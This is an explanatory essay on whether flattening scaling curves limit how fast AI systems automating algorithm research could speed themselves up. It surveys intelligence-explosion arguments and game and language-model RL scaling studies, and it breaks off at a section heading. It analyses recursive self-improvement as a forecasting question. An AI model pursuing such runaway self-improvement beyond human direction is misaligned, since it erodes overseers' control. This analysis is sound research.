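# Does the scaling of compute and sample efficiency limit how fast automated algorithm research can speed itself up?

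## What would it mean for scaling to limit automated algorithm research?

In automated algorithm research, AI systems propose, code and test changes to learning algorithms with little or no human labour. A learning algorithm is the procedure by which a program improves from data or experience, and developers use such algorithms to build modern AI systems. A better learning algorithm therefore yields a better AI system, which can then look for the next algorithm. Researchers call this loop recursive self-improvement, and they disagree about whether it would accelerate, hold a steady pace or die away. One of the main reasons to expect it to die away comes from scaling measurements, which show how much an AI system improves with more computation or data. Each further gain usually requires several times as much computation or data as the last. If AI systems' research ability improves in the same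 way, the loop may have little power to speed itself up.

Early versions of automated algorithm research already exist. In *From AI Assistant to AI Scientist* (2026), language-model agents start from GRPO, a common method for training language models, and repeatedly propose a variant, implement it, verify it, evaluate the result and reflect on it. They found variants that outperformed GRPO. *Auto-Research Arena* (2026) gives research agents nine targets, each of which requires making a language model more efficient while maintaining its quality. At AI companies, people still direct most of the work. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites a count by the AI developer Anthropic, which found that its AI systems completed 1% of its research and development on their own, with only broad human supervision, in March 2026 and 26% in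 August.

### The terms

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts itself so that actions that led to high reward become more likely. The reward might be the score in a video game, or 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one when a language model is learning mathematics.

Sample efficiency is how little experience a learner needs to reach a given level of performance, with experience counted in game frames, episodes (complete plays of a game) or attempts at a problem. Compute efficiency is how little computation it needs to reach that level. One can improve while the other gets worse. If a program learns a game from a tenth of the frames its predecessor needed but processes each frame a hundred times as often, it is ten times more sample-efficient but uses ten times as much computation.

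A scaling curve is the measured relation between a fixed algorithm's performance and its compute, data or model size. In games, performance is often measured in Elo, a rating system in which a given difference between two players' ratings always corresponds to the same odds of winning.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) measures progress in algorithms by algorithmic efficiency, A, which it defines as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. If a new method halves that compute, A doubles. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by A, so a laboratory that doubles A can train on its existing machines as though it had twice as many.

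Training compute here means the computation used to train the model a laboratory deploys. Laboratories also use experiment compute to test research ideas, and inference compute to run trained models, including any that do research.

### One pass round the loop

Suppose a laboratory uses 1,000 units of compute to train a model and then runs copies of it as researchers. The copies propose changes to the training method, write the code and test each change on small models. One change also works at full size, so training an equally capable model now takes 500 units. The laboratory can still use 1,000 units and get a better researcher, as capable as a model that would previously have taken 2,000 units to train. Or it can train a model as capable as the old one with 500 units and use the other 500 to run more copies as researchers. Either way, the new researchers then look for a way to halve the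 training compute again.

Spending on running models is easier to reason about than spending on training them. Chan and colleagues point out that halving the cost of running a model directly doubles the number of AI researchers. Better training yields a more capable model, and they assume that the effective number of researchers grows in proportion, which they call potentially questionable. This assumption could err in either direction. For example, a huge number of mediocre researchers may be no substitute for one genius, in which case the assumption undervalues the gain in capability. The philosopher Toby Ord makes a related distinction in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). He says that growth models that treat A as efficiency describe an "efficiency explosion", and that an explosion in intelligence itself still lacks a model.

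Whether the next halving arrives sooner than the last depends on how much the workforce has gained and how much harder the next halving is. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) calls these "recursive gain" and "frontier hardness". It also includes a delay, because a discovery doesn't speed up research until the improved system is used to do that research.

### Three curves

Much of the confusion about scaling and self-improvement comes from running three different curves together.

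The scaling curve shows how a fixed algorithm's performance changes with compute. The laboratory moves along it by paying for more machine time, which raises the score without any new discovery.

Tracking efficiency over calendar time shows how fast A has grown. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the training needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, at predicting text fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, so A doubled roughly every nine months. Chan and colleagues use a doubling time of about 4.5 months, from work that compares models across benchmarks. The pace therefore depends heavily on what counts as "the same capability". Neither figure measures how much work the progress took, and the field added both researchers and machines over those years.

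If we plot efficiency against research effort instead of time, the slope is the returns to research, r. This is the number of doublings of A that the field gets for each doubling of its cumulative research effort. Economists call r an elasticity, the percentage change in an output when one input rises by one per cent.

An invented example shows how much these can differ. A fixed algorithm scores 40 on a test with one unit of training compute. The first doubling of compute adds 10 points and each later doubling adds half as many as the one before, so the score can never pass 60 and the scaling curve flattens severely. Each doubling of cumulative research effort doubles A, so r is exactly 1 and the curve of efficiency against effort does not bend. Training compute stays at one unit as research proceeds. The last three columns give the year in which research reaches each row, under different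 assumptions about who does the research.

| Effort so far (researcher-years) | A | Test score | Ten researchers, no feedback | Number of researchers grows with A | Ten researchers, skill grows with test score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 2 | 50 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 40 | 4 | 55 | 3 | 2 | 2.6 |
| 80 | 8 | 57.5 | 7 | 3 | 5.5 |
| 160 | 16 | 58.75 | 15 | 4 | 11.1 |

Ideas get harder to find in every column, since each doubling of A takes twice as much work as the one before. But when the workforce doubles along with A, every doubling takes one year, even after the test score has almost stopped changing. (With r above 1, the intervals in that column would shrink, and the loop would show self-sustaining acceleration, meaning progress that keeps getting faster with no growth in compute or human labour.) When research skill follows the test score instead, the feedback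 saves about four years out of fifteen, and its effect is visibly shrinking because research skill flattens along with the scaling curve.

So a flat scaling curve limits the loop only to the extent that research output depends on what the curve measures. The example also overstates how much the loop can speed up, because it assumes that researchers working in parallel never duplicate each other's work and that experiments require no resources.

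### From Good to the dispute over diminishing returns

The idea of the loop goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, already expected an "explosion" once a machine was good enough to design a better one. His best-known version of the argument is in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966; sometimes dated 1965), which defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". Most of the later dispute is about the word "unquestionably". Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, argued that the argument needs a "proportionality thesis", that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate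 increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He thought diminishing returns were among the most promising grounds for resisting this thesis, since a 10% gain might lead to a 5% gain in the next generation and 2.5% in the one after. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, compared the problem to a nuclear pile, where the reaction grows only if each neutron leads on average to more than one further neutron. One of the positions he described was an "intelligence fizzle", in which most interesting tasks require exponentially more computing power for a linear gain in performance, so that reinvested effort soon produces almost no further improvement.

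### The limiting argument

The fizzle is the ancestor of the argument from scaling, which runs as follows.

1. For a fixed algorithm, performance rises slowly with compute and samples: each further gain of the same size costs several times as much as the last.
2. Skill at research follows the same kind of curve.
3. Research needs experiments, and the compute for experiments is fixed.
4. Therefore each round of self-improvement yields less than the round before.

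Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) comes closest to making this argument in print. He cites a survey by Thompson and colleagues of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, in which exponential increases in computing power accompanied only linear gains in performance. He adds that good ideas get harder to find as the easier ones are used up, and that this is a feature of the problem, so it would remain if AI did the research. However, he is arguing against sustained growth in intelligence across many orders of magnitude, and he grants that diminishing returns may not severely threaten research that goes only slightly beyond present knowledge. The limiting argument could therefore fail for the third doubling of A even if it holds for the thirtieth.

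What counts as "slowly" in the opening premise also depends on the measure. Elo is logarithmic in the odds of winning, and a gain of about 120 points doubles those odds. If each doubling of compute added 120 points, Elo would rise only linearly as compute grew exponentially, but the odds of beating a fixed opponent would rise in proportion to compute. Chalmers argues that for any measure of intelligence on which the explosion argument succeeds, there is almost certainly a rescaled one on which it fails. Thorstad replies that critics of the existing metrics are welcome to produce one that shows consistent exponential growth, and that nobody has. For algorithm research, the natural measure is how quickly an AI system finds the next doubling of A, which an Elo rating doesn't show.

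The argument therefore depends mostly on the premise about research skill, which people often skip. *Evidence on recursive self-improvement from current ML*, a forum post written nearly a decade after Yudkowsky's report, observes that the known scaling laws are strongly sublinear and concludes directly from this that the returns on self-improvement are below one. That treats a curve for a fixed algorithm as a curve for research. The post concedes that the link between better predictions and the ability to get more compute was uncertain, and that almost all the scaling laws then known came from training language models on text. There were some early ones for reinforcement learning, but none for self-play, in which a program learns by playing against itself, or for programs that plan ahead with a model of their surroundings.

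### The opposing argument

The case on the other side accepts that scaling curves flatten.

1. A better algorithm shifts the whole scaling curve, so that the same performance costs less compute.
2. The saving turns into research labour, through more AI researchers or better ones.
3. A doubling of research effort has historically brought at least one doubling of A.
4. Researchers can stretch a fixed supply of experiment compute, by learning more from small runs and by making each run cheaper.
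5. Therefore each round can come as quickly as the last, or more quickly, until the room for improvement runs out.

Chan and colleagues defend most of this, but warn that the data are limited and the models stylised. The argument gets its force from the number of AI researchers that could be run. They estimate that OpenAI can generate on the order of ten trillion tokens (word fragments) a day, and that a model uses around half a million on a research task that would fill a person's working day. That gives about 20 million researcher-equivalents, with a range of 2 million to 200 million, provided that expert-level models cost no more to run than today's. A workforce that large could do a lot to compensate if the quality of each researcher levelled off, but it would also need compute for its experiments. *AutoResearch-RL* (2026) treats research as reinforcement learning, with each code edit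 as an action and the trained model's validation score as the reward. It presents as a welcome prospect a future in which available compute, rather than human time, limits the rate of discovery. The limiting argument starts from a similar premise about experiments but treats it as a constraint.

### What would settle it

Scaling studies of game-playing programs and of language models under reinforcement learning bear on only one premise in either list, that performance rises slowly with compute and samples. Histories of how much research went into each gain in sample efficiency can be used to estimate how steeply efficiency rises with research effort, and the opposing argument holds only if that rise is steep. Both kinds of evidence rely on games, so their weight depends on whether research is enough like a game for the findings about skill, or about returns to effort, to carry over.

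The premise about experiments depends on the elasticity of substitution, an economic measure of how easily one research input, such as labour, replaces another, such as experiment compute. Automated searches for algorithms illustrate it in practice. In *From AI Assistant to AI Scientist*, every candidate needed a full training run, so the budget limited how many ideas the agents could try. Comparisons of old and new algorithms at several sizes instead test whether a better algorithm frees compute at any scale or helps only in large training runs.

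The most direct evidence would be a measurement of progress over successive rounds of the self-improvement loop. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) proposes looking for "recursive improvement scaling laws" that would predict from the earliest rounds when and at what level progress will plateau. This is still a proposal, so forecasts have to combine separate estimates of the loop's parts.

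## How does skill at games grow with compute and experience?

The argument for a limit starts from the claim that a fixed algorithm's performance rises slowly with compute and samples. Games are well suited to testing this claim because researchers can train hundreds of small players with little compute and rank them by having them play each other. Three studies from 2021 to 2023 provided the basic measurements. Later studies have mostly tested whether curves from small runs predict the results of larger ones, and how far extra computation can make up for limited experience.

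### Hex on boards of different sizes

In Hex, two players take turns placing tokens on a diamond-shaped board, and the first to connect their own two sides wins. The rules are the same on a board of any size, so a researcher can make the game harder just by using a larger board. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, used this to vary the difficulty of the game as well as the size of the learner. He trained about 200 players on boards from 3×3 to 9×9 with AlphaZero, an algorithm that learns a game only by playing against itself. A neural network suggests moves, a tree search looks ahead from them to find stronger ones, and training adjusts the network to match the results of the search.

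Jones varied compute by changing the network's width and depth and the length of training, and kept most other settings constant. He saved 2,800 snapshots of the players during training and rated them using about 700 million games. He anchored the ratings with MoHex, an existing program that plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9, and set perfect play to zero Elo.

For each board size, he then took the best rating that any player reached at each level of compute. Below a certain amount of compute the players are no better than random. Above it, their ratings climb in a straight line against the logarithm of compute until they flatten out at perfect play. On the sloping part, his fit is

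Elo = 510 × log₁₀(C) − 430 × b − 4,400

where C is training compute in floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) and b is the width of the board. So each tenfold increase in compute adds about 500 Elo. Making the board one row and column larger takes away 430, and a player needs about seven times as much compute to win them back.

On a 9×9 board, the formula reaches zero, the rating for perfect play, when log₁₀(C) is 8,270 ÷ 510, or about 16.2. Perfect play therefore takes about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations, which Jones's program could perform in just under three hours on one graphics card. A player with a tenth of that compute has a rating of −510 and would win about one game in twenty against a perfect player. A player with a hundredth has a rating of −1,020 and would win about one in 350. Each tenfold increase in compute adds 510 Elo, but going from a tenth of the compute to the full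 amount takes ten times as many extra operations as going from a hundredth to a tenth.

These constants are less certain than they look. When Jones rated every player against a single strong opponent instead of against all the others, he got 600 Elo per tenfold of compute and a nearly tenfold cost for each step in board size. His text also puts the compute needed to improve on random play at four times as much per step, whereas his fitted constants imply about two. The shape held up better. Fits to the small boards predicted the curves for the larger ones, and the error shrank quickly as he added boards. He had wondered whether ratings would jump at some point, as they might if a player suddenly hit on a key insight, but he found no jumps. (The formula does assume the same slope on every board, so it can't show whether harder problems also flatten the curve.)

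Jones also measured how far training compute can replace inference compute, which in AlphaZero means the size of the tree search before each move. On the 9×9 board, ten times as much training let a player keep its rating with about a fifteenth of the search, until there was no search left to remove. For example, a player that had needed to examine 150 positions per move could manage with 10. This surprised Jones, who had expected a given gain in skill to take much less inference compute than training compute. He explained that a search only has to solve the position on the board, while training has to prepare the network for every position that might arise. If automated researchers followed the same pattern, a laboratory could use extra training to run many more copies at the same level of skill.

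### Connect Four and Pentago

The model behind Elo gives each player a strength, and the odds that one player beats another are the ratio of their strengths. Elo is logarithmic in strength, so if it rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, strength rises as a power of compute. The exponent is 1 if players gain 400 points for each tenfold increase in compute, and larger if they gain more. Neumann and Gros (2022) made this connection in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* and calculated an exponent of about 1.3 for Jones's players.

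Jones noticed that a player with twice its opponent's compute wins about two-thirds of the time. The same would happen if each player drew random numbers in proportion to its compute and the highest number won. That pattern requires an exponent of exactly 1. An exponent of 1.3 corrects the win rate to 71%.

Neumann and Gros trained AlphaZero players on Connect Four and on Pentago, a game in which players end each turn by rotating a quarter of the board. Strength grew at almost the same rate in both games, although Connect Four offers at most 7 moves per turn and Pentago up to 288. With ample training, strength rose as the number of network parameters to the power 0.88 in Connect Four and 0.87 in Pentago. When compute was limited and the network was the best size for that compute, strength rose as compute to the power 0.55 in both games, or about 220 Elo for each tenfold increase in compute.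 The trend continued until the players were close to perfect.

This is less than half of Jones's slope, and Neumann and Gros didn't know why. They suggested that Hex might be a different kind of game, or that the gap might arise because Jones made his networks deeper as well as wider. A slope measured in one game is a poor guide to the slope in another, even when the learning algorithm has the same name.

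In their results, the best network size grows as compute to the power 0.62 or 0.63, so with ten times the compute, the best network is about four times larger and the rest of the increase goes to more self-play. Larger networks also learned more from the same number of positions. But the most compute-efficient players stopped training long before they had finished improving, because by then the compute was better used on a larger network.

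*AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024), a later paper in the same line of research, added Oware and Checkers, where the power laws held partly or fully. It also found that how often each board position comes up follows a power law. Even random play produces one, because a game branches out from a single starting position. Some of the regularity in the scaling curves may therefore come from the structure of board games, which would give less reason to expect it in other domains.

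### Games without an opponent

Single-player games have no opponent, so researchers usually measure the average score per episode. In *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023) found that this score doesn't rise smoothly with compute. In StarPilot, a side-scrolling shooter, a player gets 1 point for each enemy it destroys and 10 for reaching the end of the level. It takes some skill at aiming and dodging to average 5 or 10 points, but not much more to average 15 or 20. A plot of score against compute therefore has bends that come from the scoring rules and have little to do with learning.

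Their solution was to replace the score with "intrinsic performance". They train a family of networks of different sizes, and the intrinsic performance of any player is the least compute with which some member of the family reaches the same score. If the cheapest way to average 15 points takes 10¹⁵ operations, then every player that averages 15 has an intrinsic performance of 10¹⁵. With this measure the learning curves became regular, and the following law fitted them:

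I^(−β) = (N₀/N)^a + (E₀/E)^b

Here I is intrinsic performance, N is the number of parameters and E is the number of interactions with the game. N₀ and E₀ are constants, and a and b determine β. The first term on the right is the shortfall from too small a network, and the second is the shortfall from too little experience. When one term is large, shrinking the other barely helps.

Hilton and colleagues fitted the law to three games from the Procgen benchmark, which generates new levels automatically. Their main results, from networks of varying width, were:

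| Game and mode | Size exponent (a) | Experience exponent (b) | Best network size grows as compute to the power |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun, easy | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| CoinRun, hard | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.43 |
| StarPilot, easy | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| StarPilot, hard | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| FruitBot, easy | 0.53 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| FruitBot, hard | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.42 |

In StarPilot's hard mode, for example, the best way to use ten times the compute is to make the network about 3.5 times larger and train it on about 2.9 times as much experience. The value in the last column is about 0.76 for a one-against-one version of the strategy game Dota 2. The team warned against relying on the precise values, partly because they took snapshots from long runs instead of training separately for each compute budget.

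Intrinsic performance can't show whether compute has diminishing returns. On the best runs it equals compute by definition, so doubling the compute doubles it, however little the player improves. We need a measure of success in the game itself. CoinRun has one, because each episode ends with the player either collecting a coin or failing to. In that game, ten times the compute cut the ratio of failures to successes by a factor of between 2.5 and 3.

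The law also implies a limit on how much size alone can improve sample efficiency. In the hard mode of StarPilot, it predicts that an infinitely wide network would match the final performance of the largest real one after about half as many interactions. To average around 20 points, the infinitely wide network would still need about 18 million interactions, roughly 10,000 times as many as a person. The team acknowledges that this comparison is unfair to the network, because people can already see when they start playing. For Dota 2, where the program receives a structured description of the game, the team puts the gap at a factor of 100 to 1,000. A bigger network won't close gaps like these, so most of the improvement would have to come from a different algorithm or from training on something else first.

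Another experiment tested the effect of less precise feedback on a learner that had to label handwritten digits. The researchers made the algorithm spread the credit for each reward over more and more earlier actions, and the number of samples it needed rose roughly linearly with the length of this horizon. As with larger Hex boards, making the problem harder mostly increased the resources needed to reach a given level of skill and did not make the curve much flatter.

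### A test at a hundred times the compute

The early studies mostly described existing data. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (Zheng, Lyle and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) instead fitted curves to small runs and checked them against larger ones. The runs used A2C, a standard algorithm in which one output of the network chooses actions and another estimates future reward, on StarPilot and Craftax, games in which players fight enemies and explore dungeons.

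Solo players were given Elo ratings, instead of intrinsic performance scores, based on imaginary matches. Two players attempt the same 1,024 game instances, and the higher score wins each one. Elo rose by 241 points for each tenfold increase in compute in StarPilot and by 224 in Craftax. The table compares these gains with those in board games, using the published fits.

| Game | Source | Elo per tenfold of compute | Elo per doubling | Win rate with twice the opponent's compute |
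|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hex | Jones | 510 | 154 | 71% |
| Connect Four and Pentago | Neumann and Gros | 220 | 66 | 59% |
| StarPilot | Zheng and colleagues | 241 | 73 | 60% |
| Craftax | Zheng and colleagues | 224 | 67 | 60% |

At about 120 Elo per doubling of the odds, a Hex player's odds against a fixed opponent grow faster than compute does, whereas in the other games it takes 3.2 to 3.5 times the compute to double them. If we measure skill in Elo, the claim that performance rises slowly holds in every row. If we measure it in odds, it fails for Hex. (The similarity of the last three rows may be a coincidence, since a match between solo players counts only who scored higher and ignores the margin.)

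The predictions came from runs of up to 10¹⁷ operations. At ten times that compute, they were about 41 Elo too high in StarPilot and 45 too low in Craftax. At a hundred times, they were about 80 too high in both. Zheng and colleagues count this as a success, and predictions from average score did far worse at the tenfold test. But among runs that used the network sizes their laws recommended, the last tenfold increase in compute added only about 210 Elo in StarPilot and 123 in Craftax, noticeably less than the fitted slope predicts. With one such step per game, we can't tell whether the curve is starting to flatten or the largest runs had poor settings.

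The longest Craftax run also set a benchmark record of 54.0%, up from 20.6%. It used 135 billion frames, compared with 4 billion for the previous record. The team was trying to make the best use of compute and did not try to limit the number of frames, so the record is not evidence about sample efficiency.

Craftax also had a reversal that doesn't show in the overall trend. A larger network beat a smaller one at 10¹⁴ operations, lost to it at 3 × 10¹⁴, and was ahead again by 10¹⁵. Zheng and colleagues think the players first learned to fight, then stopped when they discovered how to enter the dungeon. Swapping one skill for another doesn't require a larger network, and the smaller one had seen more of the game for the same compute. The researchers doubt that a single scaling law applies to every environment.

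### Trading samples for computation

A2C learns from fresh experience and then discards it. Value-based reinforcement learning trains a network to predict how much future reward each action will bring. Old experience is still useful for this, so the learner can store it and train on it many times, which uses samples more efficiently. Researchers can therefore choose how many training updates to run per new sample. More updates get more out of each sample but require more computation.

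Researchers had long regarded these methods as unpredictable at scale. Rybkin, Nauman and colleagues (2025), in *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably*, tested this on twelve tasks with simulated robots. They found that, for a given target score, the possible combinations of samples and compute lie along a smooth curve, and that the number of updates per sample determines where on it a training run falls. This is the data-compute frontier. For tasks from the DeepMind Control suite, their fitted law is

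D = D₀ × (1 + (u/0.45)^(−0.74))

where D is the number of samples needed, u is the number of updates per sample and D₀ is the minimum for the task. As u grows, the second term shrinks towards zero and D approaches D₀, but it never goes below it.

Each update processes a batch of stored samples, so total compute is 10 × (parameters) × (batch size) × u × D, where 10 is the number of arithmetic operations per parameter for each sample processed. The best batch size shrinks as u grows, because training on the same data too often makes the network overfit, meaning that it fits its stored experience too closely and predicts worse on new data. In the fit, the best batch size is proportional to u^−0.47, so doubling the updates less than doubles the compute.

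For a task in which a simulated cheetah learns to run, D₀ is 350,000 samples and the network has 4.92 million parameters. The law then gives these options for reaching the same score:

| Updates per sample | Batch size | Samples needed | Compute (operations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 565 | 544,000 | 1.5 × 10¹⁶ |
| 2 | 408 | 466,000 | 1.9 × 10¹⁶ |
| 4 | 294 | 419,000 | 2.4 × 10¹⁶ |
| 8 | 213 | 392,000 | 3.3 × 10¹⁶ |

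Going from one update to eight saves 28% of the samples but uses 2.2 times the compute. The compute needed per sample saved rises steadily, and is more than six times as high between four and eight updates as between one and two. Eight updates might still be worthwhile if the samples come from a real robot that wears out, but one is probably better with a fast simulator.

The trade-off between samples and compute is better on the OpenAI Gym tasks. Rybkin and colleagues fitted different constants for these tasks, and with them the same change from one update to eight saves 55% of the samples for 81% more compute. The curves also predicted results that the team had left out of the fit, both at settings with more data and at settings with more compute. However, the networks were small, and the team kept their size fixed on each set of tasks. The team also had no theory to explain why a power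 law should fit.

In *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL*, Fu, Rybkin and colleagues (2025) then varied the size of the network. They added to the law a term that shrinks as the network grows, so a learner can save samples by making more updates, using a larger network, or both. A mixture of the two works best. For the same compute, increasing only the number of updates required 26% more data on average than the best mixture, and enlarging only the network required 11% more. The law's estimates of the data needed were off by 10% on the settings used to fit it and by 18% beyond them.

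The same study found that one reason small networks do badly here is that they produce poor training targets. In value-based learning, the network produces part of its own targets, since its estimate of the reward from one step relies on its estimate for the next. Fu and colleagues trained a second network only to copy the first network's targets. When the first network was small, the second predicted poorly on new data no matter how large the second was, so the fault lay mainly in the targets. Large batches then made the problem worse by fitting the bad targets more precisely.

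Neither larger networks nor more updates remove D₀. In the cheetah example, even unlimited updates would save only 36% of the samples needed with one update per sample. But D₀ depends on the algorithm as well as the task, so a better algorithm could have a lower D₀. These laws therefore limit how much sample efficiency a laboratory can gain from more compute, but not how much it can gain from research.

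### What a better algorithm would be worth

On these curves, a doubling of algorithmic efficiency, A, that holds at every level of skill would raise Elo as much as a doubling of compute does, by 154 in Hex and 66 in Connect Four. In Jones's fit for the 9×9 Hex board, perfect play takes about 4,400 times the compute at which players first improve on random play. Twelve doublings of A would close that gap with no extra compute. Jones used the same algorithm throughout, so the data don't show how long those doublings would take.

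Before he started measuring, he had improved the algorithm by adapting another team's tree search method, which let him get good play from far smaller searches than usual. That change affected every player in the study equally, so it doesn't appear in his curves. To see how fast algorithms improve, we need cases where researchers changed the method while the game stayed the same, such as the sample-efficiency records on Atari games.

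## How does reinforcement learning scale for language models?

Developers build a language model in two main stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. In reinforcement learning, the model then attempts problems whose answers a program can check, such as maths questions with known results or coding tasks with tests, and training makes successful attempts more likely. This stage taught models to reason at length before answering and to work as agents over many steps. AI systems that do research need both skills, so the scaling curve for this training is more directly relevant to how fast automated research can speed itself up than any curve from a board game.

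### What a model learns from one attempt

In GRPO, the reinforcement learning method that the agents in *From AI Assistant to AI Scientist* set out to improve, the model makes several attempts at the same problem, say 16. Each attempt is a long chain of reasoning that ends in an answer, and a checker gives it a reward of 1 or 0. The algorithm calculates each attempt's "advantage" by subtracting the group's average reward from the attempt's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. It then makes every token in the above-average attempts more likely and every token in the below-average ones less likely.

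Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are right. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from the problem even though the attempts used compute.

A right-or-wrong verdict carries at most one bit of information, and it carries a full bit only when success and failure are equally likely. If the model succeeds with probability p, the average information per attempt is

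−p log₂(p) − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A pass-or-fail reward gives 0.34 bits of information per attempt when the model succeeds once in 16 attempts, and 0.08 bits when it succeeds once in 100. A single attempt can be more than 10,000 tokens long. In pre-training, the model predicts every token of the text. Toby Ord estimates that reinforcement learning gets less than a ten-thousandth as much information per unit of compute as pre-training.

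The verdict also doesn't show which steps of the reasoning helped. If an attempt spends thousands of tokens on unhelpful reasoning and then reaches the answer by luck, GRPO reinforces the unhelpful reasoning too. It takes many attempts to average out such accidents, much as Hilton and colleagues' digit-labelling learner needed more samples when they spread credit over more actions. One remedy is to reward intermediate steps. According to *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go* (2026), rewards for final answers take little compute but give a weak signal, while models that score intermediate steps give more signal but add inference compute.

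However, bits are a poor measure of how much a model improves. A pre-trained model may already produce the right reasoning sometimes, and a small amount of information could be enough to make it do so reliably. So we have to measure the scaling curve directly.

### Higher ceilings and faster learning

The largest public measurement comes from Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, who used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor). In most of their experiments, they trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 52,000 maths problems, going through the set repeatedly. They tested it on 1,000 problems they had held back, with 16 attempts at each. The pass rate followed an S-shaped curve:

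R − R₀ = (R_max − R₀) × 1 / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

Here R is the pass rate after C GPU-hours, R₀ is the pass rate at the start, and R_max is the limit it approaches as compute grows. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is.

Two of their runs show how the numbers work. The first used their final recipe, ScaleRL, with up to 14,000 tokens per attempt. Its C_mid was 2,542, its B was 1.92 and its ceiling was 61.0%. The second allowed about 32,000 tokens, and had a C_mid of 11,272, a B of 1.89 and a ceiling of 64.5%. The fraction on the right of the formula gives the share of the total gain that each run has made:

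| GPU-hours | Share of gain, shorter attempts | Share of gain, longer attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 79% | 18% |
| 10,000 | 93% | 44% |
| 20,000 | 98% | 75% |
| 40,000 | 99.5% | 92% |

If both runs had started with a pass rate of 30%, the run with shorter attempts would reach 59% at 10,000 GPU-hours, compared with 45% for the run with longer attempts. The run with longer attempts would overtake it at about 35,000 GPU-hours. By then the run with shorter attempts would have almost no room to improve, because each doubling of compute cuts its distance from the ceiling to roughly a quarter of what it was.

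Khatri and colleagues distinguish changes that raise the ceiling on a model's performance from changes that only help the model reach it sooner. Longer attempts, larger batches and larger models raised the ceiling. With the same recipe, the larger model Llama 4 Scout had a ceiling of 71%, and it overtook the smaller model with a sixth of the smaller model's reinforcement learning compute. Changing how the algorithm averages its training signal, or which problems it trains on and when, mostly affected how quickly the model reached its ceiling.

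The software that generated the attempts and the software that trained on them computed slightly different probabilities for the same tokens. One of the biggest improvements came from doing the last step of that calculation at higher precision, which raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. But when the team removed this fix from the finished recipe, the 8-billion-parameter model did almost as well. Removing any of the other components they tested also left the ceiling within their error margin of 2 percentage points, and mostly changed the speed. So we can't add up the gains from separate improvements, and a ceiling measured with one recipe may come from a flaw that another part of the recipe can fix.

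Ceilings also complicate the definition of algorithmic efficiency, A. A change that halves C_mid without otherwise changing the curve doubles A at every pass rate. But a recipe with a ceiling of 52% never reaches 55% with any amount of reinforcement learning compute, so a recipe that does reach 55% has an infinite efficiency gain over it at that pass rate. A forecast that assumes each discovery multiplies A by a fixed amount cannot represent this well.

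For one algorithm, one model and one set of problems, these curves are about the best evidence for the premise of diminishing returns. They come close to stopping, whereas the game curves only flatten on a logarithmic scale. They are also predictable. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of the longest run matched its results up to 100,000. However, ScaleRL combined existing methods and had a higher ceiling than the published recipes the team compared it with. Research therefore raised the limit without changing the model or the problems.

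### Larger models learn faster

Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, varied the size of the model instead. They used GRPO on Qwen2.5, a family of open models with the same architecture and between 0.5 billion and 72 billion parameters, and trained 63 models on 50,000 maths problems. Their measure was the share of 500 held-out problems that a model got wrong, L. For a model with N parameters, they fitted

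log L = −k(N) × log X + E(N)

where X is either compute or the amount of training data, and E(N) reflects the model's starting level. The slope k(N) shows how quickly the model learns. As an illustration, if k were 0.1, ten times the compute would cut the error rate by about a fifth, and halving it would take about 1,000 times the compute.

Larger models started with fewer errors and also learned more from each problem. Up to 32 billion parameters, they learned more per unit of compute as well. But the gains in learning speed shrank as the models grew, and Tan and colleagues fitted them with

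k(N) = K_max / (1 + N₀/N)

No model, whatever its size, learns faster than a maximum rate, K_max. A model with N₀ parameters learns at half that rate, and one with four times as many learns at 80% of it. These shrinking gains were visible between the two largest models. At equal compute, the 32-billion-parameter model was ahead of the 72-billion-parameter one at first, because it needed less compute to run and could complete more training steps.

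Tan and colleagues found that a model trained repeatedly on the same small set of problems did nearly as well as one trained on a larger set, and that the total number of training steps mattered most. At least in maths, a shortage of checkable problems may therefore be less of a constraint than a shortage of compute for attempting them.

Tan and colleagues' formula predicts that errors will keep shrinking towards zero. When Khatri and colleagues fitted a similar power law to the first half of their longest run, it predicted an eventual pass rate of 100%, but the actual rate levelled off near 65%. Tan and colleagues' straight lines may be the middle stretch of the same kind of S-shaped curve. The lines are a reasonable way to compare how fast models learn, but a poor way to predict where their performance will level off.

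### How to divide the attempts

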